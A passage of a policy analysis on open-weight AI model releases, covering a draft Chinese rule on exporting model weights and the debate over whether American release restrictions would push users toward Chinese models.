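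For open models, the draft would change little at first. Derivatives of weights that are already public could circulate freely, and a developer would normally get permission for a new release as soon as it applied. But the ministry would learn of restricted releases in advance, and it could later slow or refuse permission without creating a new system. CNAS calls the draft a potential shift in China's long embrace of open weights. That fairly describes the power the ministry would gain, though the ministry lists encouraging open source among the draft's aims.

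The policy's effect depends heavily on how broadly officials read the prohibited category, because almost any strong coding model can write malicious code. If the category covers only tools built for that purpose, developers could still publish general models, but if it covers every model that is good enough at the task, they could no longer publish China's best models, however open the rest of the policy is. How broadly officials read the restricted category matters too, because it includes AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, which defenders also want from these models.

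The notice also requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies while the ministry prepares the final rules. Registration covers licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, and companies must name the recipient and the destination country on the form. The form suits a contract with one foreign customer, but a developer who publishes weights for the whole world can't fill it in meaningfully. The interim rule evidently didn't halt open releases, since Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the rule took effect. The public consultation closed on 15 November.

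If Beijing restricts open models in future, security seems a more likely motive than politics. An August essay in Tech Policy Press argues that Beijing is unlikely to restrict them out of fear that dissidents might use them, because identity checks and surveillance already limit what anyone can organise online in China. In its own explanation, the ministry stresses attacks on critical infrastructure. Beijing also has reasons to keep releases open, including the help Chinese developers get from programmers abroad.

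### Would restrictions send users to foreign models?

Opponents of limits on American open models often argue that users would switch to Chinese ones. Just Security's essay on open models and American power says that most governments, universities and start-ups will never train a frontier model, and many can't afford to depend on closed ones. It predicts that if American developers stopped publishing weights, these users would build on Chinese models and China's progress would continue. Hedlin's safety case for American releases depends on the same prediction.

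There is good evidence that many users need open weights from some developer. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed how they were built, 17 started from scratch, 19 started from an existing open-weight model and 4 did both. So 23 of the 40 depend at least partly on a model someone else chose to publish.

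The evidence that restrictions would cause a shift to China is weaker. In Longpre and colleagues' data, Chinese developers overtook American ones in recent downloads by August 2025, when no American law stopped anyone from publishing weights. Price, quality and the number of releases must explain that change. It supports only part of the argument, by suggesting that users switch suppliers readily.

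The argument also depends on the type of restriction. A duty to test a model before release might delay it by a few weeks, which would drive few users away from American models, but a ban on publishing weights would drive away everyone who needs the weights. Tech Policy Press's article on risk reviews for open models makes a similar distinction about the July campaign, agreeing that bans are a terrible idea but arguing that this doesn't exempt open models from the risk-reduction duties that apply to closed ones.

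For misuse, the displacement argument is the marginal-risk argument applied to countries, so it fails for a model that is well ahead of every open alternative. In December 2026, it is a much stronger defense of Ergo, which Kimi K3.1 Pro beats on most public tests, than of an open release of Claude Fable 5.2, which would give everyone abilities that Kimi lacks.

Displacement also depends on the other country continuing to publish. Each government can cite the other's open models as a reason not to restrict its own, but loses that excuse if both impose restrictions. Just Security suggests a neutral international agency whose safety tests both would accept. In September, the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but these don't commit them to common rules on releasing weights. A joint rule would cover nine of the ten companies behind the most prominent open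 models, but not Mistral, Apertus or anyone else outside the two countries with enough chips.
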